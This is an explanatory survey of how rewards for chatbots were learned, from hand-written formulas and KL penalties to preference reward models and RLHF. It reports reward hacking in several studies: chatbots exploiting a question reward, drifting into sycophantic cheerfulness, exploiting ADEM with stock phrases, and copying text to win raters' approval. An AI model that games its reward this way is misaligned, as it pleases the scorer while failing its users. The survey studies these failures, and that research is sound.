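Training on conversations with real people is the direct way to avoid a bad simulated partner. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots online, recorded 14,232 exchanges with people, and trained new chatbots on the recordings. They avoided training chatbots during live conversations because a chatbot that learns from strangers may pick up abusive language before anyone has tested it.

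Most of Jaques and colleagues' formulas scored the person's reaction to a reply. They counted each "ha" in the next message as laughter, counted the words the person typed, and measured how positive the message was with a network that had learned to predict emojis. They also rewarded long conversations and replies similar in meaning to the person's message. These rewards were meant to be harder to exploit because the chatbot doesn't write the person's messages. The exception was a reward of 0.5 for using a question word and another 0.5 for a question mark, which didn't depend on the person's response. The researchers recognised that it was easy to exploit, but gave it the largest weight of the seven rewards in the total, about 0.16.

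Learning from recordings also leaves a chatbot's overestimates uncorrected. The basic method, *Q-learning*, estimates the total future reward for each possible next word and favours the word with the highest estimate. The chatbot had 20,000 words to choose from, and most of them never appeared at a given point in the recordings, so many estimates were little better than guesses. The highest of many guesses is usually too high. If all 20,000 words were equally good and the errors were random and followed a bell curve, the top estimate would be about four standard deviations above the truth. A chatbot that learns by talking to people can discover such an error by trying the overrated word, but one that learns from recordings never gets to try it.

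Without any restraint, the trained chatbot asked a question on every turn and always wrote the maximum of 30 tokens, which are words or punctuation marks. Its questions included "where did you say to me?" This behaviour came from both a loophole in the question reward and errors in the learner's estimates. Jaques and colleagues tried to reduce the errors by making several estimates with random parts of the network switched off and using the lowest, but this didn't help much on its own.

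### The KL penalty

Keeping the policy close to the network it started from helped most. A *KL penalty* does this by reducing the policy's reward as the probabilities it gives to replies move away from the starting model's. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The idea was already established in control theory, and the penalty later became part of RLHF, which trains chatbots on the scores of a model of human preferences.

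Let τ be a sequence of words, q(τ) the probability that the policy writes it, and p(τ) the probability that the starting model does. Training tries to maximise

L = E_q[r(τ)] / c − D_KL(q ‖ p)

E_q means the average over what the policy writes, and r(τ) is the total reward. The number c sets the balance between the two parts. The larger it is, the less the reward counts. The divergence is

D_KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(τ) × [log q(τ) − log p(τ)]

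The sum runs over all possible sequences. Because it weights each one by q(τ), it is also an average over what the policy writes, and both parts of L fit inside one average:

L = E_q[ r(τ)/c + log p(τ) − log q(τ) ]

The word probabilities multiply to give p(τ) and q(τ), so their logarithms add:

L = E_q[ Σ_t ( r_t/c + log p(a_t | s_t) − log π(a_t | s_t) ) ]

Here a_t is the word at position t, s_t is everything before it, r_t is any reward at that point, and π is the policy's probability for the word.

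The first term is the hand-written reward, scaled by c. The second, log p, penalises words to which the starting model assigns a low probability. It is −2.3 for a word with a probability of one in ten and −13.8 for one in a million, so a garbled sentence receives a large total penalty. The third, −log π, is larger when the policy assigns the word a low probability, which encourages variety. Without this term, log p would push the policy towards the starting model's most probable reply, which for many networks of that period was a dull one. If the policy and the starting model assign a word the same probability, the last two terms cancel and only the reward remains.

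The same algebra shows what the ideal policy looks like. For whole replies *y*, define

q*(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/c) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then r(y)/c + log p(y) equals log q*(y) + log Z, and substituting this into L gives

L = log Z − D_KL(q ‖ q*)

A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. L is therefore highest when the policy equals q*. Under this policy, the probability of each reply is its probability under the starting model multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward.

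In this invented example, three replies to "What's up?" have different rewards, and c is 2, the value that Jaques and colleagues used.

| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | Probability × e^(reward/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not much, just got home." | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| "I'm so glad to hear from you!" | 0.002 | 4 | 0.015 |
| "where did you say to me? where did you" | 0.000000000001 | 6 | 0.00000000002 |

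The garbled question has the highest reward but remains extremely unlikely. It would need a reward of about 46 to become as likely as the first reply. The gushing reply goes from one fifth as likely as the plain one to about one and a half times as likely. The penalty stops training from promoting gibberish but still lets it promote anything people commonly say, including empty flattery.

It also allows repetition. A policy that always gives the same reply has a divergence of −log p(y), which is 6.2 for the gushing reply and 27.6 for the garbled one. Repeating one natural sentence therefore incurs a fairly small penalty, which a high enough reward would outweigh.

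### Polite, cheerful and less popular

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the work with about 45,000 exchanges and a different starting model. They also published ratings for the starting model of the 2019 experiment, so readers can compare each trained chatbot with the network it came from. Each total is the sum of five ratings, for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

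| Chatbot | 2019 experiment | 2020 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reward training | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| Q-learning without a penalty | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| Q-learning with the KL penalty | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| A smoother form of Q-learning with the KL penalty | 14.67 | 11.30 |
| Best-scoring word among samples from the starting model | 10.58 | 10.17 |

(The 11.91 is probably a misprint for 10.91, since the five separate ratings add up to 10.92. That would make the benefit of the penalty slightly larger.)

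The penalty clearly improved on unrestrained training in both experiments. The method in the last row used the starting model differently. At each step, it drew a few words from that model and kept the one with the highest estimated reward. In the 2020 experiment, raters gave this method 1.49 for fluency, even lower than the 2.85 for unrestrained training, although the starting model had proposed every word. Jaques and colleagues explain that the reward estimates drifted during training until they were unrealistic for ordinary language.

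None of the trained chatbots did as well as its starting model. In both experiments, the gap between the starting model and the best trained chatbot is wider than the 95% confidence intervals can explain. In 2020, Jaques and colleagues had even given the trained chatbots some advantage by trying three stopping points for each one and picking the best by chatting with it. In the 2019 paper, they mentioned the problem only in a footnote, where they said that training had improved users' measured reactions but not the quality ratings. They suggested that the rewards didn't fully cover what makes a good conversation.

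In the 2020 experiment, the combined score for users' reactions improved from −0.04 for the starting model to 0.25 for the smoother method with the penalty, measured in standard deviations from the average, but the total rating fell from 16.03 to 11.30. This is reward hacking, but because the English is readable, it is harder to spot than in a reply like "where did you say to me?"

The restrained chatbots had become cheerful, polite and supportive. One answered "what's up?" by telling the user it was "so happy that you're not alone". Jaques and colleagues hadn't rewarded politeness. They noticed the change after training, then measured it with lists of phrases such as "you're right", "congrats" and "have a great day". Bots trained only on users' laughter became especially supportive and cheerful. Presumably people in the recordings had reacted well to kind remarks, so the chatbots made more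 of them, whether or not they suited the conversation. Rewarding people's reactions kept chatbots from earning reward by asking endless questions, but it also trained them to please users. This behavior was harmless, but it resembled the sycophancy that later appeared in chatbots trained on human ratings.

The chatbots also repeated themselves more than the starting model, even though avoiding repetition made up 30% of the weight in the 2020 reward. Diversity ratings fell from 4.05 to 2.65 with the penalty and Q-learning. Jaques and colleagues suggested that there were too few recordings, so the chatbots kept to the narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards.

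They then trained a separate chatbot on each reward alone, always with the KL penalty. These are the totals from 2020, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Reward | Total rating |
|---|---|
| Less repetition by the chatbot | 15.48 ± 1.97 |
| Words in common with the user's message | 14.60 ± 2.00 |
| Users' votes on replies | 14.53 ± 1.96 |
| Positive sentiment from the user | 14.40 ± 2.25 |
| Laughter from the user | 14.28 ± 1.96 |
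| Questions from the chatbot | 14.05 ± 2.14 |
| Similarity in meaning to the user's message | 12.85 ± 1.77 |
| Positive sentiment from the chatbot | 12.05 ± 1.91 |

The chatbot rewarded for avoiding repetition, which it could do without the user's help, came first. See and colleagues had also found repetition to be the biggest weakness of ordinary chatbots. Rewarding the user's cheerfulness gave a better result than rewarding the chatbot's own, which came last. The top six totals are too close to rank with any confidence, and all eight are below the starting model's 16.03. The question reward, which had contributed to gibberish when training had no penalty, was now about average. In the 2019 experiment it scored 14.71, second of eight behind the reward for positive sentiment from the user, which scored 15.40. Like the two learners that Saleh and colleagues compared, these results show that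 the same formula can be disastrous or fairly harmless depending on how training uses it.

The votes came from buttons for marking replies good or bad, and were the most direct human judgment in either experiment. As a reward, they ranked sixth of eight in 2019, with a score of 13.00. Jaques and colleagues blamed the effort of voting. Users voted so rarely that most replies had no vote to learn from, whereas every user message had a sentiment score. The researchers concluded that people's reactions were a more practical source of rewards than their explicit judgments. The 2020 results support this less strongly, because the votes came third and none of the formulas was clearly better.

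In 2020, Jaques and colleagues also used the votes to choose the reward formulas. They began with 30 candidates, checked which ones were higher for replies that users had voted for, and trained on those that passed. Conversation length and the use of specific, less common words both failed this test.

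## Scores learned from human judgments before pairwise comparisons

Learned rewards predate the hand-written formulas of 2016. Preference reward models learn from choices between replies, but researchers had been fitting scores to other kinds of human data since the 1990s, such as satisfaction scores after phone calls, yes-or-no answers, marks out of five for single replies, and ordinary conversation with no judgments at all. The kind of data limited what each score could predict and how far researchers could trust it as a reward.

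### Satisfaction with a phone call

In the 1990s, researchers compared two programs that gave out train times by phone. One asked callers to confirm what they had said before moving on, with questions like "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?" The other went straight to its next question and left callers to object to any mistake. The first program completed more tasks, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the researchers had no way to tell whether task completion or conversation length mattered more.

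In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed letting callers' satisfaction decide. Their formula for the quality of a call is

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success. It compares the details that the caller and the program exchanged with the details that the task required, and corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of details that match, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the total number of turns or the number spent correcting mistakes. N converts each measure into standard deviations from its average, so the weights are comparable. The weights α and wᵢ come from linear regression, which finds the values that best predict the satisfaction scores callers gave. By contrast, the researchers picked the weights for the 2016 self-play reward themselves.

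Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 callers. The regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and corrections a weight of 0.78, and together they accounted for 92% of the variation in satisfaction. The total number of turns dropped out of the regression because it was correlated with the number of corrections. The program with the lower success rate scored higher overall because its callers spent much less time correcting it, although the difference wasn't quite statistically significant. Like later reward models, the formula can score new calls without further human ratings once the weights are known.

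Walker and colleagues warned against applying a fitted formula to other programs or tasks without testing it there. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes such tests on three real systems, for email, voice dialling and train schedules. The formulas could predict ratings, but how well they generalised depended on the system, and they couldn't distinguish between groups of users.

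The method also requires knowing what the caller wanted. Researchers can assign tasks in an experiment, but real callers don't state their goals in advance, and people who are just chatting may not have any. According to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), researchers now use PARADISE mostly as a baseline, partly because newer chatbots are too complex for it.

### Asking callers only when unsure

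In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) removed the need to know the caller's goal. Their system gave callers information about roughly 150 restaurants and similar venues in Cambridge. It earned 20 points for a successful call and lost one point per turn. This scoring formula was still written by hand, but a model learned to judge whether a call had succeeded.

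Callers' own verdicts weren't reliable enough to use directly. A paid caller assigned to get a phone number and an address might forget to ask for the address and still report success. An earlier method kept only the calls where the caller's verdict agreed with a check against the assigned task. In Su and colleagues' experiment, that method needed about 700 calls to get 500 usable ones, and it couldn't work for real callers, who have no assigned task.

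Su and colleagues used one network to compress each call into 64 numbers. A second model used callers' answers after similar calls to estimate the probability that the caller would report success, allowing for errors in those answers. After an initial period in which it asked more often, the system asked for the caller's verdict only if this probability was between 15% and 85%. Otherwise it relied on the estimate. It asked 454 times over three training runs totaling 2,550 calls.

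In the later part of training, 90.9% of callers reported success with the system that learned from fewer answers, compared with 87.1% for a system that trained on every caller's answer. The first system presumably did better because its model reduced the effect of careless answers.

The model was much worse at recognising failure than success. When it relied on its own estimate, it identified only 52% of the 204 calls that callers considered failures. The other hundred or so earned the full 20 points. Its overall accuracy was about 95%, but always predicting success would have been right 90% of the time. Su and colleagues acknowledged that task success may be too simple a goal for many commercial systems.

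### Passing for human

Jiwei Li and several colleagues from the self-play experiment tried a reward for casual chat that needs neither a task nor human judgments. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017), the chatbot's reward is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the last reply in a conversation. The training data were film subtitles, so people supplied only examples of conversation.

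The two networks are trained in alternation. The classifier is trained to distinguish the chatbot's replies from real ones, and policy gradient raises the probability that the chatbot produces replies that pass for human. The best version also scores unfinished replies. If the chatbot answers "What's your name?" with "I don't know", a single low score for the whole reply would discourage the word "I" as much as the rest, even though a good answer like "I am John" also begins with "I". To score an unfinished reply, the program completes it in five ways and averages the scores.

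Training on this reward alone broke down within a few hours. If the chatbot happened to get worse, the classifier could identify nearly all its replies as artificial, so they earned low rewards that gave no indication of what a better reply would look like. Mixing in ordinary next-word training on human replies fixed this.

Judges preferred the new chatbot's single replies to the older mutual-information model's in 62% of cases, and the older model's in 18%. With the hand-written reward of 2016, the figures were 40% and 36%. In whole simulated conversations, the new chatbot won 72% and lost 10%, about the same as in 2016. The two experiments used different samples and conversation lengths, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement in single replies is large.

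Still, a reply that sounds human isn't necessarily one that people prefer. People say "I don't know", and a perfect classifier wouldn't penalise it if the chatbot said it as often as people do in the same situations. The ideal chatbot under this reward, as under next-word training, would reproduce the whole range of human replies, including the dull, rude and mistaken ones. But a person choosing the better of two replies can reward one that few speakers would have thought of.

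A real classifier can also be wrong about what sounds human. In 2017, Li and colleagues tested several chatbots with a separate classifier, which a perfect imitation would fool 50% of the time. Their best chatbot fooled it 9.8% of the time. The plain network reached 37.2% when the program picked each word at random according to its probability, even though some of these replies were nonsense, such as "objects pick objects up objects objects objects objects". The classifier may have learned to recognise machines by their bland replies, and so mistaken strange ones for human.

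The researchers therefore also tested whether a classifier could tell a chatbot's replies from randomly chosen human lines. The classifier was right 95% of the time for their best chatbot but only 68% of the time for the random replies. Much of that apparent success came from resembling something a person might say in some other conversation.

### Marks out of five

A more direct approach is to ask people how good each reply is and train a model to predict their answers. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) did this with a model called ADEM. Paid raters scored 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations on a scale of 1 to 5. Three chatbots supplied some of the replies and people wrote the others. The researchers meant ADEM for testing chatbots, but a model that can score any reply could also supply a reward.

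ADEM converts the conversation, the reply and a reference reply that a person really gave into vectors **c**, **a** and **r**. Its mark is

score = (**c**ᵀM**a** + **r**ᵀN**a** − α) / β

Training adjusts the matrices M and N to reduce the squared difference between the predicted marks and the raters' marks. The constants α and β only set the starting range. A reply gets a high mark if its vector aligns closely with the transformed vectors of the conversation and the reference reply.

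On replies not seen in training, ADEM's scores correlated at 0.44 with the raters' scores, compared with 0.12 for a version of the word-matching measure BLEU. ADEM therefore accounted for about 19% of the variation in human scores (the square of the correlation), and BLEU for about 1%. ADEM also ranked the four sources of replies in almost the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.95, though that correlation is based on only four points.

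A reward has to work on replies from a policy that keeps changing. When Lowe and colleagues left one source of replies out of training and tested ADEM on that source, its average correlation with human scores was 0.13. For one of the chatbots it was 0.03, which is practically no better than guessing.

Raters also tended to prefer short replies, which are often generic enough to suit many conversations, and Lowe and colleagues warned that a model trained on these raters' marks would also favor short replies. They had tried asking about specificity separately, but raters hardly agreed on it. After the researchers removed the least consistent raters, agreement was 0.12 for specificity and 0.63 for overall quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They therefore asked only about overall quality. This made the marks more consistent but left no separate mark to penalize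 the dull replies that had first led researchers to use rewards.

Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, then looked for ways to fool the model. They used Twitter conversations in which human raters had given the real reply an average score of at least 4 out of 5.

| Reply given to ADEM | Average mark |
|---|---|
| The real reply | 2.75 |
| The real reply with its words in reverse order | 2.75 |
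| The real reply with its words shuffled | 2.73 |
| The conversation so far, repeated back | 3.03 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 |
| The highest-scoring reply among 470,000 tweets | 3.93 |

ADEM scored "Fantastic! how are you?" above the real reply in 87% of conversations. A chatbot trained on ADEM's scores could have earned a good reward by learning that one sentence. The last row of the table resembles training even more closely, because it comes from a search for the highest score. People gave 250 of ADEM's highest-scoring replies an average of 1.9 out of 5.

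The formula helps to explain this because the vectors **c** and **r** are fixed for any one conversation, so the mark depends only on how far the reply's vector extends in a single direction. If it extends far enough, the reply gets a high mark regardless of its meaning. Sai and colleagues suggested that a non-linear formula might work better. They also found that nearly all of ADEM's marks were close to 2.75, which fits a weakness that Lowe and colleagues had noticed. Squared error penalises large mistakes heavily, so when the right mark is uncertain, a model minimises its expected error by predicting something near the average.

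### Marks from crowds and customers

The largest early test of learned scores with real users came from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built chatbots for Amazon's voice assistant. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes an entry with 22 components that each proposed replies. Some components filled in templates, some searched news comments and others were neural networks. Except in a few fixed cases, such as questions about its name, the chatbot used a learned score to choose among the proposals.

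Serban and colleagues collected 199,678 marks from paid workers, who saw part of a conversation with four possible replies and marked each reply from 1 to 5. A network learned to predict the marks from 1,458 features, such as word overlap and which component had proposed the reply. Unlike ADEM, it didn't need a reference reply. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with the workers' marks. About 46% of the replies it chose were ones that workers had called poor or very poor, partly because the candidates were weak, such as "bye doggie" for someone who had just mentioned owning two rabbits.

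The workers often rated generic replies too highly. Such a reply may be acceptable once but becomes tiresome when a chatbot keeps using it. Serban and colleagues adjusted the ratings by hand to correct for this, so the learned score partly reflected hand-written rules. They changed every 5 to a 4 for four components that mostly gave generic replies, and they took a point off replies made up entirely of very common words.

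The researchers also wanted to know what users thought, since a paid worker's view of one reply may differ from a user's view of a whole conversation. Alexa users could give a conversation a score from 1 to 5 when it ended. The researchers trained a simple model on 4,340 scored conversations to predict this score from each turn. The predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the real scores, and the average squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for always guessing the average. One misheard sentence near the end could sharply lower a user's score, as could the user's mood or a wish to play games instead. Dissatisfied users may also have left without giving a score.

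The team then tried six ways of choosing replies, with about two hundred users for each.

| How the chatbot chose its replies | Average user score |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 2.86 ± 0.22 |
| Score learned from workers' marks | 2.80 ± 0.21 |
| The same score, retrained on predicted user scores | 2.74 ± 0.21 |
| Policy gradient on real user scores | 2.86 ± 0.21 |
| Policy gradient on predicted user scores | 2.84 ± 0.23 |
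| Q-learning in simulated conversations, rewarded by predicted workers' marks | 3.15 ± 0.20 |

The hand-written rule used an answer from Amazon's question-answering service if there was one, and otherwise a reply from an old template program. Four of the five learned methods did no better than this rule. The fifth, which did better, was trained in a simulation that used recorded conversations and predicted what kind of message the user would send next, so the method could take later turns into account. It also chose more specific replies than policy gradient trained on real user scores, which favoured safe, generic ones.

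Even this success is uncertain. In a second test, the chatbot trained in simulation scored 2.92 and the one trained on real user ratings scored 3.06. In a third, they scored 3.06 and 3.03, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Serban and colleagues suggested that the audience had changed, with fewer children after the summer holidays and more users who had already tried rival chatbots. If so, the July and August scores are not fully comparable.

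### Why choices are easier to use than marks

Different people use the same scale differently. A simple model of a rater is

mark = u + v × quality + noise

Here u is the rater's general leniency, and v, a positive number, is how strongly their marks respond to quality. Suppose a strict rater gives a good reply a 3, and a lenient rater gives a weaker reply a 4. A model trained on these marks learns that the weaker reply is better. If both raters had seen both replies, the strict rater might have given them 3 and 2, and the lenient rater 5 and 4, so both would have picked the good reply. When one rater compares two replies, u cancels out, and v can change the size of the gap but not which reply is ahead, although noise can still cause mistakes.

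Comparisons also help when a rater becomes stricter over an afternoon, because the rater judges both replies at about the same time. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) lists such changing biases, along with inflated or overly cautious marks, among the problems that comparisons avoid. Researchers can also correct marks by subtracting each rater's average, but that requires many marks per person, and customers may leave only one.

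Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, showed how serious the problem was in 3,608 conversations about films between Alexa users and the chatbot that won the 2018 competition. Users gave 44% of these conversations the top mark. An expert who reviewed 50 of those top-rated conversations gave 27 of them a lower mark. Amazon's studies had found that users who gave several conversations the same mark could still put them in a clear order.

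Two researchers then judged about 400 pairs of conversations, choosing the one after which they would be more likely to come back. They agreed with each other well, at 0.83 on the scale where 1 is perfect. But their choices often contradicted the users' marks:

| Difference between the two users' marks | Pairs where the experts disagreed with the marks |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% |
| 2 points | 38% |
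| 3 points | 22% |
| 4 points | 16% |

When two marks differed by one point, they predicted the experts' choice little better than chance. Some of this disagreement may arise because experts and users enjoy different things. Liang and colleagues had experts make the comparisons, so their study doesn't show that ordinary users would have been as consistent.

A comparison doesn't show how much better the preferred reply was, or whether both were bad. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) found in experiments with paid online workers that comparisons were less noisy than marks and usually faster to collect. But comparisons typically carried less information, so they gave more accurate results only when their noise was low enough to compensate. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) found that people's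 direct choices differed more from the choices inferred from their marks on more subjective tasks, such as judging advertising taglines. Judging conversation is also subjective, so marks may be a particularly poor substitute for choices there.

Dialogue researchers had already used comparisons. Li and colleagues used them to test their chatbot in 2016, and Su and colleagues cite 2012 work in which users ranked pairs of dialogues to provide a reward. Su and colleagues considered this too costly for real applications. Preference reward models, which usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, later reduced this cost.

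Asking people to choose between replies also doesn't eliminate their preference for generic ones. Workers in the Alexa Prize project saw four candidates side by side, so they could easily compare a safe reply with a specific one, but they still rated the safe replies too highly.

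## How a preference reward model works and how it reached chatbots

People's choices between replies are cleaner data than marks, but they are not yet a reward. A *preference reward model* turns them into scores. It is usually a language model with a last layer that gives a single number instead of a next word. The whole method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* or RLHF, has five steps:

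1. The policy writes two or more replies to the same message.
2. A rater reads them and picks the best.
3. Developers train the preference model to give the picked replies higher scores than the others.
4. They train the policy to earn high scores, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the model it started as.
5. The new policy writes new replies, raters compare those, and the cycle repeats.

### From choices to scores

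The third step usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the model scores "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" at 1.2 and "I'm 16" at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or 69%, that a rater will prefer the first reply. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 50%.

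Training then compares this prediction with what the rater did. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log P(the picked reply preferred to the other)

If the rater picks the first reply, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater picks the second, it is −log 0.31, or 1.17.

Each choice also pushes the two scores apart or together, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave the other outcome. That strength is 0.31 when a rater picks the reply the model favored and 0.69 when a rater picks the other one. If 100 raters compare these replies and 69 pick the first, their choices widen the gap with a total push of 69 × 0.31, or 21.4, and the other 31 choices narrow it with a push of 31 × 0.69, also 21.4. The gap therefore stays at 0.8, where the model's prediction matches the share of raters who picked the first reply. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different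 scale, on which a gap of 0.8 is about 139 Elo points.

The formula assumes that one number can sum up each reply. If people prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time, the gaps between the scores add up to 1.6, and the model must predict that they prefer A to C 83% of the time. No set of scores can describe people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The scores also can't show that raters are divided. If half of them love a joke and half hate it, the joke gets the same score as a plain reply, as if nobody could tell the two apart.

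### Only differences count

Adding 5 to both scores in the example leaves the gap, the prediction and the loss unchanged. Because raters only compare replies to the same message, the model could also add 5 to the scores of all replies to one message and subtract 3 from the scores of all replies to another, and the loss would stay the same. So if a recipe scores 2 and a note of condolence written for a different message scores 1, the recipe isn't necessarily the better reply. These scores aren't entirely arbitrary, since a network tends to score similar texts similarly, but the data has no comparisons between replies to different messages to check them against. A high score also doesn't show that a reply is good, because raters may have preferred it only to a worse one.

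Policy gradient works despite this because it subtracts a baseline from the reward. If the baseline is the average score of replies to the same message, an extra 5 on all of them cancels out. With one baseline for all messages, the extra 5 would boost every reply the policy wrote to that message, good or bad. This evens out over many samples but makes training noisier.

### Training on the score

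In the fourth step, the reward for a reply *y* to a message *x* is

R = r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / p(y | x) )

Here r is the preference model's score, π is the policy's probability for the reply and p is the starting model's. The second part, averaged over the policy's replies, is β times the KL divergence, the penalty that Jaques and colleagues had used with hand-written rewards. If training has made a reply ten times as likely, the penalty lowers its reward by 2.3 × β.

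The smaller β is, the more training amplifies a mild preference. As with the earlier penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β). Suppose the two replies about being 16 are the only ones available and start out equally likely. With β at 1, the ideal policy would give the better reply 69% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it. With β at 0.1, a more typical value, it would give that reply 99.97% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of the ideal policy but moves toward it, so a reply that two thirds of people slightly prefer can largely replace the alternative.

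The fifth step is needed because the preference model was trained on replies from an earlier policy. As training continues, the policy's replies resemble those less and less, and the scores become unreliable. ADEM, the 2017 scoring model, was also unreliable when it scored chatbots left out of its training data.

### From backflips to book passages

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues first made the method work with deep networks on complex tasks, in simulated robotics and Atari games. Raters watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one, called a tie or skipped the pair. A choice took them three to five seconds. On the robot tasks, training with about 700 choices gave results close to those from training on the real scoring formulas. With 900 choices, in under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated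 robot to do backflips, a behavior for which it isn't clear how to write a formula. They allowed for careless raters by assuming that 10% of choices were random. When the preference model learned only from choices made at the start of training, the policy for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless identical rallies.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a large pretrained language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two tasks, the model continued a passage from a book. Raters picked the happiest continuation in one and the most vividly descriptive in the other. In two further tasks, the model summarised Reddit posts and news articles.

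Raters chose the best of four texts, so they had to read the passage only once for several comparisons. The loss extends the two-way formula:

loss = −log( e^(r_picked) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄)) )

With two texts, this is the Bradley–Terry loss again. Ziegler and colleagues had first asked raters to score texts from 1 to 10 and ran into the usual problems, and raters' standards also shifted as the policy changed. Choosing among four texts was noisy too. The researchers agreed on the best one only about 60% of the time, while paid raters agreed with one another 38% of the time on happy continuations and 46% on Reddit summaries. Guessing would give 25% agreement.

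In the style tasks, raters preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 human choices to the original model's for 88% of passages in the happy task and 86% in the descriptive one. Training on 20,000 choices made no clear difference. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model on scores from a network trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices for 77% of passages, so a ready-made measure of positive language was a poor substitute for asking people which passage was happier.

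Raters judged only style, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they trained the model on the review network's score without the penalty, it wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!"

### Summaries that copied

For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 choices and compared two ways of collecting them. In the fixed version, raters compared only texts from the original model. In the fresh version, they kept comparing the current policy's texts while it trained, and the researchers retrained the preference model 19 times along the way. These are the results for the fresh version, with three raters voting on each item:

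| Compared with | Reddit posts: fresh version won | News articles: fresh version won |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 96% | 91% |
| The original model after imitating human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| The fixed version | 64% | 65% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Fresh choices helped with summaries but made no difference in the style tasks. (For Reddit posts, the paper's introduction gives 71% instead of 64%.) Ziegler and colleagues suggested that style needs very little data. The evidence for summaries isn't strong, because training runs varied a lot and repeating them with human raters was expensive. On Reddit posts, for example, the version with 60,000 choices lost to one with 30,000.

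The model had learned to copy, which explains why it beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the text. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. It copied selectively, reproducing the first three words of 28.3% of all Reddit posts but of only 0.2% of those that opened with "hi", "hello" or something similar.

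Copying tends to keep summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries made only claims that the text supported, compared with 8 and 19 for the model that had imitated human summaries. Raters were instructed to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Still, accuracy doesn't explain why they nearly always preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were mainly checking for copying, because it is a quick way to check accuracy. The preference model may therefore have learned this shortcut from the raters.

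They blamed this partly on collecting choices during training. By the time they identified a careless rater, the preference model might already have learned from that person's choices. They recommended collecting a batch of choices, training the policy with the preference model frozen, and then collecting another batch.

A preference model can identify the worst replies as well as the best, so a sign error can train a language model to write what raters reject. This happened to Ziegler and colleagues during work on the happy task, when a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural English. The instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the passage it was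 continuing. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run, as workers at Toyota can stop the assembly line.

### Ranking replies to any request

OpenAI returned to summaries in 2020 and then applied the method to whatever its customers asked for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting models, called InstructGPT, which were built from the language model GPT-3. Most requests were for writing, answers or ideas, and only 8.4% were for chat.

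About 40 contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked between four and nine replies to the same request, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. The rankings covered 33,000 requests. The preference model learned from every pair, with the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over each ranking. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfitted because each reply appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one request in a single update. Before training the policy, they shifted all the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. This didn't affect the loss, which depends only on the differences between scores.

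In a test that split the contractors into groups, preference models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. Two contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have.

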